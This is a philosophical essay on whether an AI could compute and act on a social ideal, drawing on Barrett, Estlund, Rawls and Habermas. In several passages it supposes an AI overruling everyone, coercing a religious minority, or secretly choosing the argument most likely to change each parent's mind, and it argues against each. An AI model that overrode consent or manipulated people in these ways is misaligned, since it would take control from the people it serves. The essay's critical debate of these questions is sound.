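Barrett divides judging an arrangement into two steps, predicting what would happen under it and then deciding how good that would be. One can infer that computed reflection mainly improves the second step, while Gaus's doubts are about the first. In Arbital's version, the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, so if the AI can't predict how an untried economy would work, they can't either.

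A capable AI would probably make better predictions than people do. It could examine all 59,049 of Page's arrangements and track far more interactions than any committee could. It might also find a route nobody had noticed, such as a pair of reforms that together take society from 6 to 7 without passing through 2. If it could shorten the journey from four generations to ten years, the losses in the first table would mostly disappear, though the chance of success would still have to be above one half.

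But people's limited intelligence is only one reason for doubt. Even a cleverer forecaster would have no data on how an untried arrangement works. Barrett adds that forecasts about the distant future depend on inventions and shocks that nobody could have predicted, such as the printing press or the world wars. Schmidtz mentions container shipping, which cut the time food typically spent at the docks from two weeks to two hours. No visionary's plan for distributing food included it. An AI might foresee some inventions because it would make them itself, but it would still have to predict what later, more capable AIs would invent.

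The interaction of parts also limits how much a better forecaster gains. In some complex systems, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every d years, a forecast that starts with error e stays within an acceptable error a for

d log₂(a/e)

years. Suppose errors double every five years, and an AI starts with a tenth of the error that human experts do. Its forecasts would stay useful for only about 17 years longer than theirs. Nobody knows whether societies behave this regularly, but the example suggests that even a large advantage in accuracy might not reach as far as an ideal that is generations away.

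An AI that followed Arbital's formula would have to assign a probability to every outcome, including those for which Gaus thinks no useful probability exists. It might then choose a distant arrangement mainly because it had overestimated how good that arrangement would be. Designers could test for this by having the AI forecast the effects of one reform, then of two together, then of three, in places that were about to try them. If its accuracy fell quickly as the number of reforms increased, they would have good reason to distrust its forecasts about a whole new society.

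An AI with enough power could also make its forecasts more accurate by preventing people from reacting to its plans. Barrett's worries about backlash depend on what Schmidtz calls the political fact of life that no one chooses for everyone. An AI could escape those worries by overruling everybody, but that would be a terrible way to make its task easier.

### Viatopia

Barrett thinks step-by-step reform is too shortsighted and an ideal is too hard to identify. He proposes that reformers instead make institutions "better at getting better". Such institutions would try many solutions, keep those that worked, drop those that failed and learn from both. Reformers could then think about the long term without choosing an ideal to aim at.

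MacAskill's viatopia, a state from which society could find its way to a very good future, is a similar idea on a larger scale. He contrasts it with utopia, which requires describing the end state, and with "protopia", steady improvement without a particular destination. He worries that if people have no positive goal, competition between companies and countries will determine the future by default. Part of his answer is to look for what he calls societal primary goods, which would be useful to a society whatever it eventually decided to do. The name recalls Rawls's primary goods, such as liberties and income, which are useful to people whatever their plans.

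The numbers from before help to separate the three approaches. Suppose society stands at 6 and has three options. It can move permanently to a new arrangement that scores 7. It can set out for 10 and risk ending at 2. Or it can stay at 6 for now and build institutions that would let it try for 10 and return to 6 if the attempt failed. A reformer who wants steady improvement takes the 7, and a utopian sets out. Someone who wants viatopia builds the institutions. If the attempt has an even chance of success, its expected result is then

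0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

before the costs of building the institutions and making the attempt. With two independent attempts it would be 9. Being able to return also means that a much smaller chance of success is enough. Any chance above one quarter beats the permanent 7, so reformers can be far less certain about the ideal.

This is a strong argument for keeping changes reversible, but it assumes that society could return. People who did well under the failed arrangement might fight to keep it, and some changes, such as altering human psychology, might remove the wish to go back.

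Calling a state of the world a viatopia also requires a forecast. It implies that the state is on the way to a very good future, and Gaus's doubts about utopia apply equally to this claim about the distant future. MacAskill can partly avoid this problem by relying on features that people can judge without knowing where society is going. For example, they can see that a law that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it is easier to correct than one that nobody can repeal. But such features may not be enough to get society there, especially since MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead most people to agree on what a very good future is.

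Readers raised more practical objections when Forethought published MacAskill's essay on the subject. One complained that there is no "we" to choose a direction, because most people are unwilling or unable to have that discussion and the rest agree on very little. Others doubted that there would be enough time, or enough public will to slow down, before superintelligence arrived. These problems are serious for viatopia but worse for utopia, which requires far more agreement. Steady improvement requires the least, since people can agree to fix one thing without agreeing on anything else.

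Another reader asked whether a safe superintelligence would be much better than humans at answering such questions. If it gave the answer and acted on it, this would be computed reflection again. Designers might instead give an AI viatopia as its target, in one of two ways. The AI could estimate the chance of a very good future from each state of the world, but it would need a definition of "very good", which is what computed reflection was supposed to provide. Or it could aim for a list of features, such as a low risk of extinction and laws that people can repeal. The list seems the safer choice because people could check whether the AI was achieving these features. But designers would have to use their present judgment to decide what went on it.

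One reader suggested viatopia "all the way down", meaning that society should never settle on a final answer. This would keep a society from committing itself to a future that only seemed excellent. But keeping options open is valuable mainly because people may one day use them. In the example, a society that could safely try for 10 but never did would stay at 6. It would do better to try, while keeping the means to turn back for as long as it could.

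## What may be done on the way to a computed ideal

A society that knows its goal must still choose how to reach it, and some ways of reaching a good goal are wrong. Rawls assigned this problem to nonideal theory. Laurence (2023) explains in *Justice in Theory and Practice* that Rawls wanted reformers to look for policies that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

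*Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) describes how Simmons developed these conditions. A policy is permissible if it does not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply, though neither Simmons nor Rawls says where that limit lies. It is politically possible if reformers have some hope of putting it into practice under current politics. It is likely to be effective if it will probably move society in the right direction. Philosophers can judge whether a policy is permissible, but judging the other two conditions takes social scientists who know the particular society.

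Two of these conditions depend on what the reformer can do. Ordinary reformers face voters, courts and opponents, who stop many bad ideas along with some good ones. A powerful AI would presumably find nearly everything politically possible, because it could persuade or overpower anyone who objected. Almost all the restraint on it would then have to come from moral permissibility, the condition that Rawls and Simmons left vaguest.

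### Urgent injustices and the long route

Simmons adds that reformers should deal with more grievous injustices before less grievous ones. This can conflict with his worry that an improvement now may block full justice later. Hendrix reports that Simmons allows reformers to choose a policy that is morally worse in the short term so that full justice remains possible.

Suppose a military government that tortures its prisoners offers to stop if the opposition accepts a constitution giving the army permanent control of the courts. Ending the torture is the most urgent task, but accepting the offer might rule out a just society. On Simmons's view, the opposition could have good reason to refuse. If it refused, the prisoners would go on being tortured for the sake of people who might one day have fair courts.

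The answer depends largely on whether the constitution would really be permanent. Constitutions that claim to last forever often don't, and the opposition could accept the offer and keep working to change this one. Nobody can undo torture, so the opposition should probably accept. Simmons's exception seems right in principle, but reformers will seldom know that a path has closed for good.

Hendrix suggests starting with the injustices that people already know how to fight, partly because existing power relations may distort the judgment of the theorists who describe the ideal. The same distortion could affect the designers of a computed ideal when they choose its starting conditions.

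### Whether distance from the ideal settles what is permitted

To put grievous injustices first, reformers have to know which ones are grievous. Rawls thought they could tell by how far each departs from perfect justice. If he was right, the ideal would also help people judge what they may do to resist an injustice, since they may generally go further against a severe one than a mild one.

Barrett first considers a simpler gauge, on which reformers' methods should resemble their goal. A movement for democracy, for example, should run itself democratically. This is often good advice, but the ideal society would also be peaceful, and it doesn't follow that nobody may use force against a despot. Defenders of the view usually weaken it to the claim that reformers should respect the values behind the ideal. Those values then determine what is permissible, and the ideal is again unnecessary.

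The version based on severity is harder to dismiss. Laurence reports Estlund's point that calling slavery profoundly unjust requires a threshold of justice to measure from, not merely a comparison with some alternative.

Barrett tests this version with two cases in which the gap between a society and the ideal grows. In the first, a woman discovers that her society contains slavery. She may reasonably conclude that force is permissible to end it. In the second, she learns nothing new about her society but adopts a more demanding ideal. She used to think that people's prospects could justly depend on their talents and choices, and now she thinks they should depend only on choices. Her society is further from her ideal than before, but it would be strange if this alone made violence permissible. Barrett tentatively concludes that the severity of an injustice does not depend on its distance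 from the ideal.

He also explains Rawls's view that citizens of a nearly just society may resist only peacefully. Such a society is a working democracy, where peaceful protest can succeed and violence usually does more harm than good. Those reasons are enough to rule out violence, so someone who thought such a democracy was far from just could accept the same limit.

The test is convincing when the new ideal is only a stricter version of the old one. But Barrett admits that a change from an egalitarian ideal to a libertarian one could alter what counts as an injustice, and so which responses are permissible. A computed ideal might bring as large a change. If an AI concluded that some ordinary practice was a grave wrong, it should be able to say who suffers from it and how, so that people could investigate. A finding that society was further from the ideal than anyone had realized would not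 by itself be a reason for harsher methods.

### Which duties carry over

Kant thought that the rules of a perfectly moral community also bind people in the actual world. Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, compares this view with Rawls's use of full compliance to work out each person's fair share. Moen argues that fairness never demands more than this share, even when others do nothing.

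Suppose 100 households need a flood wall that costs $100,000, so that each owes $1,000. If 20 refuse to pay, the wall costs each of the other 80 households $1,250, and on Moen's view it would be unfair to require the extra $250. But if the wall is worth $3,000 to each household, insisting on fair shares leaves them all worse off, because the wall doesn't get built. Moen accepts that enforcing fairness can have such results, and treats fairness as one value to weigh among others. So we can conclude from the ideal that the 80 have a complaint, but not that they should go without a wall.

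Other duties lapse altogether. In a just society people should usually tell the police where a suspect is hiding, but they should not do so under a government that jails people for their religion. The duty depended on the police protecting people's rights, and these police don't. A judge with corrupt colleagues still has a duty to refuse bribes, because the people in court are still entitled to an impartial hearing. To find out whether a duty carries over, people have to ask what it was for. A description of the just society can remind them that the duty exists there, but it doesn't explain what the duty is for.

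### Limits on the transition

Reformers often impose **transition costs**, the losses people bear between leaving one arrangement and enjoying a better one. Rawls's argument for fair shares assumes that everyone gains from cooperating. People who die before the better arrangement arrives gain nothing from it, so that argument cannot justify imposing these losses on them. They may choose to sacrifice something for their grandchildren, and a modest tax for a sea wall that takes 50 years to build seems acceptable. A plan that ruins one generation's lives for the benefit of later ones is much harder to defend, particularly if the first generation had no say in it.

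Because Rawls gives the basic liberties strict priority, they cannot be traded away. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, asks why these liberties should matter so much if giving some of them up would lead to far more just decisions. He notes a possible answer in Rawls, that an injustice can be justified only if it prevents a worse one. The treaty between Rawls's city-states fits this answer, because the captives would otherwise have died and so gained from the trade themselves. A plan that enslaved some people to bring a just society closer for others could not be defended this way.

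Consent also limits what may be done. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) gives the example of a doctor, whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from medical skill. Hardly anyone has consented to be governed, so Estlund proposes that a government can have authority over people if it would have been wrong of them to refuse consent. He does not extend this to coercion or invasive acts. So even if someone would be wrong to refuse an AI's offer to cure her prejudices, her refusal would not give the AI permission to cure them anyway.

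Irreversible steps need better evidence than reversible ones. Barrett imagines a pandemic in which one of several new drugs would stop the disease at once, but nobody knows which, and the others may cause severe reactions. Doctors should run trials first, even though this rules out the ideal outcome of giving everyone the right drug immediately. The same caution applies to social change. If people lose something important for a result that never comes, their loss is no longer justified, and if the step was irreversible, nobody can restore what they lost.

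### Being right and being in charge

An AI could respect all these limits and still lack the authority to decide the matter. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he imagined the economist Bryan Caplan arguing that economists know best and so should get more votes, and replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

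He does not deny that some people know better than others what the law should be, but he argues that it takes another premise to show that they have a right to rule. The obvious premise, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws, is a bad one. Under that premise, people could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholics were correct, and if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

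Estlund replaces it with the principle that rulers need a justification acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist cannot veto equal rights, but a mistaken view can qualify. An atheist's objection to Catholic rule would count even if the pope did know the will of God.

Estlund thinks democracy can meet this standard, and compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner just because she thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds her even if it is mistaken, because trials have some tendency to reach correct verdicts and people with very different outlooks can recognize this.

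Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, objects that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Estlund gives this objection some support when he says that voters with systematic prejudices could easily do worse than a coin flip, since a reasonable person might then doubt that democracy has even the modest accuracy he relies on. But the objection threatens Estlund's defense of democracy more than Estlund's point about the fallacy, because even if no government could satisfy every reasonable person, it wouldn't follow that whoever is right may rule.

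### An AI whose ideal is correct

Now assume that an AI has worked out the ideal with no errors in the definition or the calculation. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by those who know best do not apply to AI rule. Estlund worried, for example, that educated voters might share a bias that nobody had noticed, but assuming that the ideal is correct removes that worry.

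Assuming that the AI is right does not remove the expert/boss problem, because Estlund already granted that the experts might be right. People living under the AI could not confirm the assumption, and many could reasonably doubt it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Estlund's argument to a superintelligence and adds that citizens cannot publicly discuss reasons they cannot follow.

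The same paper describes Joseph Raz's theory, which is more favorable to the AI. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, and a correct AI would seem to meet that condition. This is a good argument for listening to the AI, but a weaker one for letting it use force. An excellent doctor may not force treatment on a patient, even if the patient is foolish to ignore the doctor's advice.

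Medicine also provides an objection to demanding explanations, since many patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to one that doctors can explain. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) replies that showing a decision to be right does not settle who should have made it or how. The medical example supports this reply, because the patient chooses the unexplained treatment.

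*Automatic Authorities* (2024) goes further and argues that developers should not build all-powerful aligned AI systems, any more than people should hand power to "a benevolent but capricious human dictator". An AI with the correct ideal might not be capricious, but it would still be a dictator.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that if people voted to put an AI in charge, the authorization would in effect be unconditional, since nobody would seem qualified to challenge a judgment that everyone regarded as superintelligent. It proposes instead to treat collective judgments that an AI helps to find as tools for self-discovery, with no binding force. People could use a computed ideal in the same way, by reading it, arguing about it and adopting the parts that convinced them.

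Donahue's own objection is that AI rule would leave a people too little opportunity for moral achievement. It does seem valuable for a nation to abolish slavery itself instead of having a machine do it. But it would be wrong to leave anyone enslaved so that the rest of the nation could earn the credit. The objection applies better to cases where delay does little harm.

### When the stakes are high

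Estlund also gives the best reply to his own position. Adults may overrule young children, who are not competent to make some decisions and could seriously harm themselves. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* he asks why the same reasoning would not allow the wise to overrule ordinary voters. The case for overruling voters may even be stronger in one respect, because people have a strong claim to run their own lives, but a bad vote also harms others. Estlund supports democracy and thinks the challenge must be met, but he leaves it unanswered in that paper.

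He points out that a gap in competence is probably not enough to justify taking over someone's decisions. The person must also fall below some threshold, since nobody may decide for a capable adult merely by being more capable. Building something cleverer than adults would not put them below that threshold.

If enough is at stake, a lack of consent might not matter. Few people think that firefighters should let a city burn while they wait for the residents' consent, and an AI that foresaw a catastrophe could give the same reason for acting without consent.

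This seems right for emergencies, but an ideal for the whole future of humanity would turn almost everything into one. Let G be the good that the AI expects to do, p its probability of success and C the moral cost of acting without consent, all on one scale. Suppose that the AI may act whenever

pG > C

A fire can do only so much damage, which limits G, but G has no obvious limit for an ideal that might shape thousands of generations. If G is a million times C, the AI may override people whenever its chance of success is better than one in a million, so the requirement of consent would protect no one.

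A comparison of expected benefits is therefore too broad a test for the exception. Firefighters respond to a danger that residents can recognize, and they leave when the fire is out. If only the AI could see a danger before it was too late, it might have to act first and show people the evidence afterward. It could justify stopping a plague this way, but not taking charge of society indefinitely to make it better.

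### A practice that a minority values

Suppose a religious minority takes its children out of school at 13 to learn farming and prayer at home. The practice currently affects 1,000 children aged 13 to 15. A computed ideal, again assumed to be correct, includes school for all children until 16, and the AI reports that the parents would agree after ideal reflection. One of the AI's two plans is to ban the practice and enforce the ban. The other is to open nearby schools that teach farming and respect the religion, and let families choose.

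Both plans are politically possible for a powerful AI, so that condition doesn't help choose between them. It is less clear which plan is more effective. In a hypothetical case, 600 children attend school each year under the ban, while parents hide the other 400. The voluntary schools attract 300 children in the first year and 50 more each year after that. Their yearly attendance matches the ban's in the seventh year, and by the end of the thirteenth the two plans have provided the same total amount of schooling. After that, the voluntary plan has provided more. But in the first six years it provides 1,050 fewer years of schooling than the ban, and the children who miss out never chose to.

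Those children make this case harder than one in which adults risk only their own interests. Some of them may want to stay in school, and nobody needs a computed ideal to understand their claim to do so. A court could protect them now, which would make the voluntary plan less harmful without forcing the whole community to change.

Simmons's rule about grievous injustices also applies. If some of the children were being beaten, stopping the beatings would come before any argument about the school-leaving age. But if the AI improved its calculation and found that ideal schooling lasted until 18, the present practice would be further from the ideal, yet no child would be worse off than the day before, so the AI would have no new reason to use force.

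The ban might also destroy the community, if families emigrated or their traditions died out, and nobody could restore it. The voluntary plan leaves more room to correct mistakes. An AI could make that plan work faster by secretly finding the argument or image most likely to change each parent's mind. This would fail on consent, even if every parent were later grateful. (Whether people could come to accept such an outcome for their own reasons is a separate matter.)

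As for authority, a prediction that the parents would agree is not their agreement. Their actual objection is neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's view it counts even though it is mistaken. Designers would have to avoid calling the parents unreasonable just because they reject the ideal.

An elected legislature could still raise the school-leaving age after a public debate, and its law might bind the parents as a jury's verdict binds a jailer. The parents would have the same votes as everyone else, but that may be little comfort to a small minority that always loses, so the legislature should look for ways to leave them some choice. Jeffrey, who defends a limited role for expert institutions, suggests confining them to directives that give citizens several workable options. Here the options might be ordinary school, a farm school or teaching at home with regular examinations. The AI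 could help design these options and publish its reasons for thinking the practice should end.

If the community killed some of its infants, the authorities should stop it by force, without waiting for the parents to agree. But anyone can see that killing infants is wrong, so the computed ideal would add almost nothing to the case for stepping in. The AI's claim to act on its ideal would matter most when people could not see the wrong for themselves, but in those cases the AI would have the least right to use force.

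## Habermas's ideal speech situation and its critics

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed a model of a perfectly fair debate, which philosophers call the ideal speech situation. Everyone can take part, nobody uses pressure, and only the quality of the arguments affects the outcome. Habermas tried to explain what a public debate gives legislators who then raise the school-leaving age that a correct prediction does not give an AI.

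### The rules and the discourse principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry gives the main rules, which Habermas borrowed from Robert Alexy:

- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express any attitude, desire or need.
- No coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from exercising these rights.

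Participants must also avoid contradicting themselves, say only what they believe, and either justify what they say when asked or explain why they won't. Habermas never claimed the list was complete.

Habermas connected these rules to the validity of norms through the discourse principle. Under its later form, the only valid norms are those "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse". This covers laws as well as morality. Under a stricter principle for moral norms alone, a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept its foreseeable consequences for each person's interests and values.

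Habermas first tried to derive the moral principle from the rules of discussion together with a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. Hardly any of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and he gradually stopped claiming that it did. A landlord might follow every rule of fair argument in a meeting with his tenants and still see no reason to treat them fairly afterward. Ronzoni and Valentini faced a similar gap between a rule for building theories and rules of conduct.

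### Presupposition, test and blueprint

People have used the ideal speech situation for three different purposes.

As a **presupposition**, the ideal speech situation describes what people already take for granted when they argue in earnest. Someone who says "It is raining but I don't believe it" undermines her own statement, because asserting something implies believing it. Habermas uses such contradictions to identify the rules of argument. A chairman who tried to convince a meeting that its decision was fair, while admitting he had locked out the opponents, would arguably undermine himself in the same way. Speakers can make these assumptions even though actual discussions never fully live up to them.

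As a test, the ideal speech situation separates valid norms from invalid ones. If tenants accept an eviction law only because they fear their landlords, their agreement does not show that the law is valid, since they might have rejected it in a free discussion.

The ideal speech situation can serve as a **blueprint** for designing institutions. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen (not the G. A. Cohen who wrote about facts and principles) proposed in 1989 that institutions should "mirror" an ideal procedure for deliberation as far as possible. Organizers of citizens' assemblies often work this way. They select members partly by lot to make the assembly representative, give them balanced information, and hire facilitators to keep the discussion fair. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that studied AI tools for approaching the ideal speech situation.

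A presupposition is much harder to discredit than a blueprint, because it can be useful even if nobody can make it true. A blueprint fails if people cannot build the institution it describes or if a partly built version does harm.

Habermas moved away from the blueprint in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), which describes a democracy with a formal center (parliament, the courts and the administration) surrounded by a "wild" public sphere that nobody organizes. Opinions form in the public sphere, and some reach parliament and become law. Hammond (2025) recounts in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* that Habermas explicitly rejected Cohen's proposal because democratic procedures depend on surroundings they cannot regulate. He also thought that a body with a fixed agenda is better at dealing with problems than at noticing them. Near the end of his life, he complained of a "persistent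 misunderstanding" of the ideal speech situation.

### The objection to Rawls

Habermas objected that a single philosopher can work through the whole choice in Rawls's original position, which he thought people have to make together. He made the same complaint about Kant, who had each person ask which rules he or she could will for everyone. Habermas held that people must submit a proposed rule to the others and find out what they say. He criticized Rawls for designing the norms of a just society "on the drafting table" and then comparing actual society with them, because this takes over a job that belongs to citizens. Rubio Carracedo, in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, finds the comparison with Kant partly accurate and partly exaggerated.

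Habermas's main reason for requiring real discussion is that a philosopher cannot credibly claim to know what an ideal discussion would conclude if no actual discussion has taken place. Anyone who simulates a debate has to supply the other participants' arguments. A philosopher who owns a house might sincerely try to imagine what tenants would say about an eviction law and still leave out what only tenants know.

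Critics reply that Habermas's distinction between a discussion and a simulation almost disappears in practice. No meeting can include everyone a norm affects, especially people not yet born, so he has to let participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. In the extreme case, two people could hold a discussion on behalf of all humanity, and if that is allowed, it is hard to see why one person could not do the imagining alone. This reply is good when the absent people cannot speak, as with future generations, but weaker when they are tenants whom the philosopher could have asked.

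Christopher McMahon raises a different problem for the view that a norm is valid only because everyone has jointly judged it to be. If that were so, nobody would have any basis for judging the norm before the others did. Worse, a person who broke the norm would thereby withdraw her agreement, so the norm would no longer be valid and nobody could say that she did wrong. Actual discussion therefore needs a role other than making norms valid by agreement. It might be the best way to find out which norms are valid, or people might owe it to one another before they impose a norm.

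### When an AI computes the discussion

The distinction between these two roles is important for computed reflection, though applying it there is an inference.

If people need actual discussion only because they are ignorant of one another's reasons, an AI might be able to do without it. A good enough simulation would contain every argument the tenants would make and give each its proper weight, so the AI would not have to guess at their objections from one homeowner's experience. No simulated tenant would be too tired or frightened to speak. Anyone who values discussion only for its results should accept such a simulation. Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, similarly concludes that any view valuing deliberation only for leading to correct decisions supports real deliberation only where it happens to be the best method. It is also unclear what people who already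 had full information would gain by talking to one another. Arbital's extrapolated people, who know everything the AI knows, would be in that position.

Lafont thinks people are also obliged to convince others before making decisions those others must obey. Like Estlund, she denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to decide. Her reason is that "nobody can give my authorization for me". So the actual tenant can still reject a law that her simulated self accepted.

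A defender of simulation might also reply that the AI could publish the simulated debate. Tenants could read it, find arguments they had never thought of, and accept the law for the same reasons as their simulated selves. This seems right, and it would make the simulation very useful. But the tenants' agreement would then come from reading and judging the arguments, which is a way of taking part in an actual discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a compromise in which AI representatives deliberate for people who write their own input and can inspect and correct what the AI says in their name. That gives people back the power to say no, provided they read what their representative has said.

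Current simulations also match real opinion poorly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans, based on census data, and asked them eight questions from national surveys. In the main model, each demographic group's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favoring a policy more than another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times.

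Jang and colleagues then had groups of six simulated citizens debate for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place in a control condition where each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier contributions, which suggests that the other participants' arguments had little effect on the outcome. A one-line reminder of their starting position sharply reduced the changes. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as the others on most measures of discussion quality, so a debate can score well without participants influencing one another.

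Jang and colleagues built simulated citizens from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens matched neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict what the public would decide.

These results do not refute the claim that a good enough simulation would contain the same reasons. The models ran with their extended reasoning turned off, and better methods may do better. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) concludes that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind", because language models neither start with a variety of perspectives nor develop one. But engineers might correct that fault in present models. The lack of authorization is a better reason to call the difference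 one of kind, since no improvement in accuracy would remove it.

### Estlund's case against mirroring

In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, Estlund (2006) argues against Cohen's proposal that actual discussions should be as close to the ideal as possible. He agrees that an ideal discussion would tend to produce good decisions, and he reads Habermas as also rejecting the ideal as a blueprint for actual discussions.

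If the rules applied to all public communication, they would exclude much that people value. Estlund imagines three people who break them. Kurt violates equal access because he can afford to run a small press and publishes his own and his friends' poems, while most poets have no such opportunity. Emma will not address the common question of what would be best for her country, because she thinks all states are illegitimate. Francis does not give reasons, but makes films that change the views of millions by working on their emotions. Estlund thinks a society without people like them would be worse off, even if everyone followed the rules voluntarily.

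He thinks the rules would be desirable in political speeches, journalism and demonstrations if everyone followed them. But some people won't, which creates a second-best problem. When one side has already distorted the debate, calm argument from the other side may leave the distortion in place.

This can happen in a simple model with invented numbers. Suppose the reasons for a farm subsidy have a strength of 4 and the reasons against it a strength of 6. Each side's influence is the strength of its reasons multiplied by its volume, meaning how much money and pressure it uses.

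| Volume, for and against | Influence, for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 and 6 | Opponents win |
| 3 and 1 | 12 and 6 | Supporters win |
| 3 and 3 | 12 and 18 | Opponents win |

The debate in the last row is the least like an ideal discussion, because both sides are using pressure, but it has the same result as the ideal one. Too much pressure from the opponents would distort the result in their favor. If the reasons had favored the subsidy by 6 to 4, opponents who raised their volume to 5 would have won by 20 to 18 despite having the weaker case. The safest response is therefore to match the other side's pressure. In principle, people can judge the right amount without first deciding which side is right.

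### Duties after civility breaks down

Cohen's proposal suggests that people should follow the rules of ideal discussion however others behave. Some duties do hold regardless of what others do, such as the duty not to torture innocent people for fun. Others apply only while most people comply. Americans have a duty to drive on the right, but it would lapse if most drivers drove on the left. Estlund thinks civility is a duty of the second kind. Someone who never interrupts in a meeting where everyone else does probably doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

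The lapse of the rule does not by itself make all conduct permissible. Estlund wants a "breakdown theory", an account of which duty takes the old one's place. To find the new duty, people ask what purpose the old one served and look for a standard that still serves it. Civility is partly meant to let better arguments prevail. So when power has given one side an unfair advantage, people on the other side may respond with some power of their own, for example by picketing, heckling or making emotional appeals. Estlund calls this more permissive standard wide civility.

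This extra freedom still has limits. It belongs only to people whose views power has kept from a fair hearing. They may use it to offset the other side's advantage, but not to make an opposing view disappear from public awareness. Their response must be proportionate, so they may respond in kind but should not use far more force than they face. They also have to consider whether they will escalate the conflict, as they would before an act of civil disobedience.

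Estlund takes the structure of this argument from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who defended private interference to weaken dominant opinions. Estlund would strengthen the opposing side instead. Neither method restores the ideal. If someone puts a gun to my neighbor's head and my neighbor draws one too, the first threat has less effect, but the two still aren't having a free discussion. Estlund hopes only that the results will be closer to those of an ideal discussion.

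The argument is convincing where the imbalance is obvious. But in most political disputes, each side believes the other has the unfair advantage, and Estlund says little about how to tell which is right. Spending records would help in the farm case, but no such records exist for habits of thought that favor one side. An AI's simulation of a fair debate might help, for example by finding a strong argument that few people had heard. People could then check the argument themselves. If they simply trusted the simulation, an error in it could lead the wrong side to use more pressure.

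Estlund makes an exception for legislatures, courts and town meetings, which he thinks should resemble ideal discussion as closely as they can. Even if rich farm groups have won over many legislators with campaign money, an opponent should not play recordings of cash registers and mooing cows whenever one of those legislators speaks. She can do that outside the building, so the stricter rules inside hinder the debate less than they would elsewhere. The rules are also easier to enforce in a legislature, because it is clear where they apply and the members are few, visible and dependent on their reputations.

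### Whether Estlund misreads Habermas

Estlund has also criticized Habermas's theory of democracy. In *The ideal and reality of epistemic proceduralism*, Gledhill replies that this criticism wrongly assumes an instrumental conception of democratic procedure, on which a procedure is valuable because it leads to results that are good by some independent standard. Gledhill defends a constitutive conception, on which the procedure is part of what gives the results their authority. In *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, Trejo-Mathys also argues that Estlund misunderstood Habermas in accusing him of "political nihilism".

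Chess is a simple case of a constitutive procedure. A computer that correctly predicts who would win a match has not made that person the winner, because winning consists of playing the match and beating the opponent. If democratic authority works the same way, no simulation can replace the procedure, however accurate. On an instrumental conception, a more reliable method could replace it, unless another objection applied, such as Estlund's point that being an expert does not by itself make someone the boss.

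If agreement is supposed to make norms right, McMahon's problem returns, because nobody could then say that everyone had agreed to a mistake. Gledhill's position is easier to defend if it concerns only legitimacy, since a law can be legitimate because citizens made it fairly and still be a bad law. Even if Gledhill is right about Habermas, the case against mirroring still holds, because it requires only that other people's misconduct can change how one should behave in a debate.

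### The agonists' objection

Agonists are political theorists who think that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that democracy should let people express it. The best known of them, Chantal Mouffe, objects even to treating ideal discussion as a goal. As Hammond reports her argument, people can communicate only because some meanings have already prevailed over others, so a discussion free of power is impossible in principle, not just rare. Theorists who treat it as achievable make the existing distribution of power look like the result of reason, and so put it beyond challenge. Iris Marion Young added that calm argument is a style of speech that privileged people find easier, so a rule requiring it can exclude others.

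Mouffe accuses deliberative democrats of seeking a "final rational resolution" of conflict. This is unfair to Habermas, at least in his later work. He expected "enduring dissent" and denied that democracy was like "a convivial university seminar". People can always object to a decision, because every actual discussion falls short of the ideal. For example, tenants can complain that the meeting about evictions took place during their working hours, and they need some idea of a fair hearing to explain why that was wrong.

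Mouffe's objection is more damaging to some uses of AI. The "Habermas Machine", a system from Google DeepMind, uses one language model to draft statements for a divided group and another to predict which of them the members will endorse. It revises the drafts in response to criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred its statements and that these included dissenting views. The paper also cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted people to organize deliberation around reaching a consensus. Members of the group can still reject the statement, which suggests that Mouffe's objection would apply much more strongly to an AI that announced what everyone would agree on after ideal discussion and then acted on it. That would be a final resolution, and anyone who still disagreed would seem to have reasoned badly.

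Hammond accepts much of the agonists' criticism but thinks it applies to the blueprint and not to deliberative democracy. She sees deliberative democracy as a political culture in which citizens expect their rulers to justify what they do and resist all forms of domination. She considers a society where people expect public justification every day more democratic than one where they deliberate almost perfectly but only at organized events. She also worries that citizens' assemblies can give an appearance of democracy while their sponsors choose the questions.

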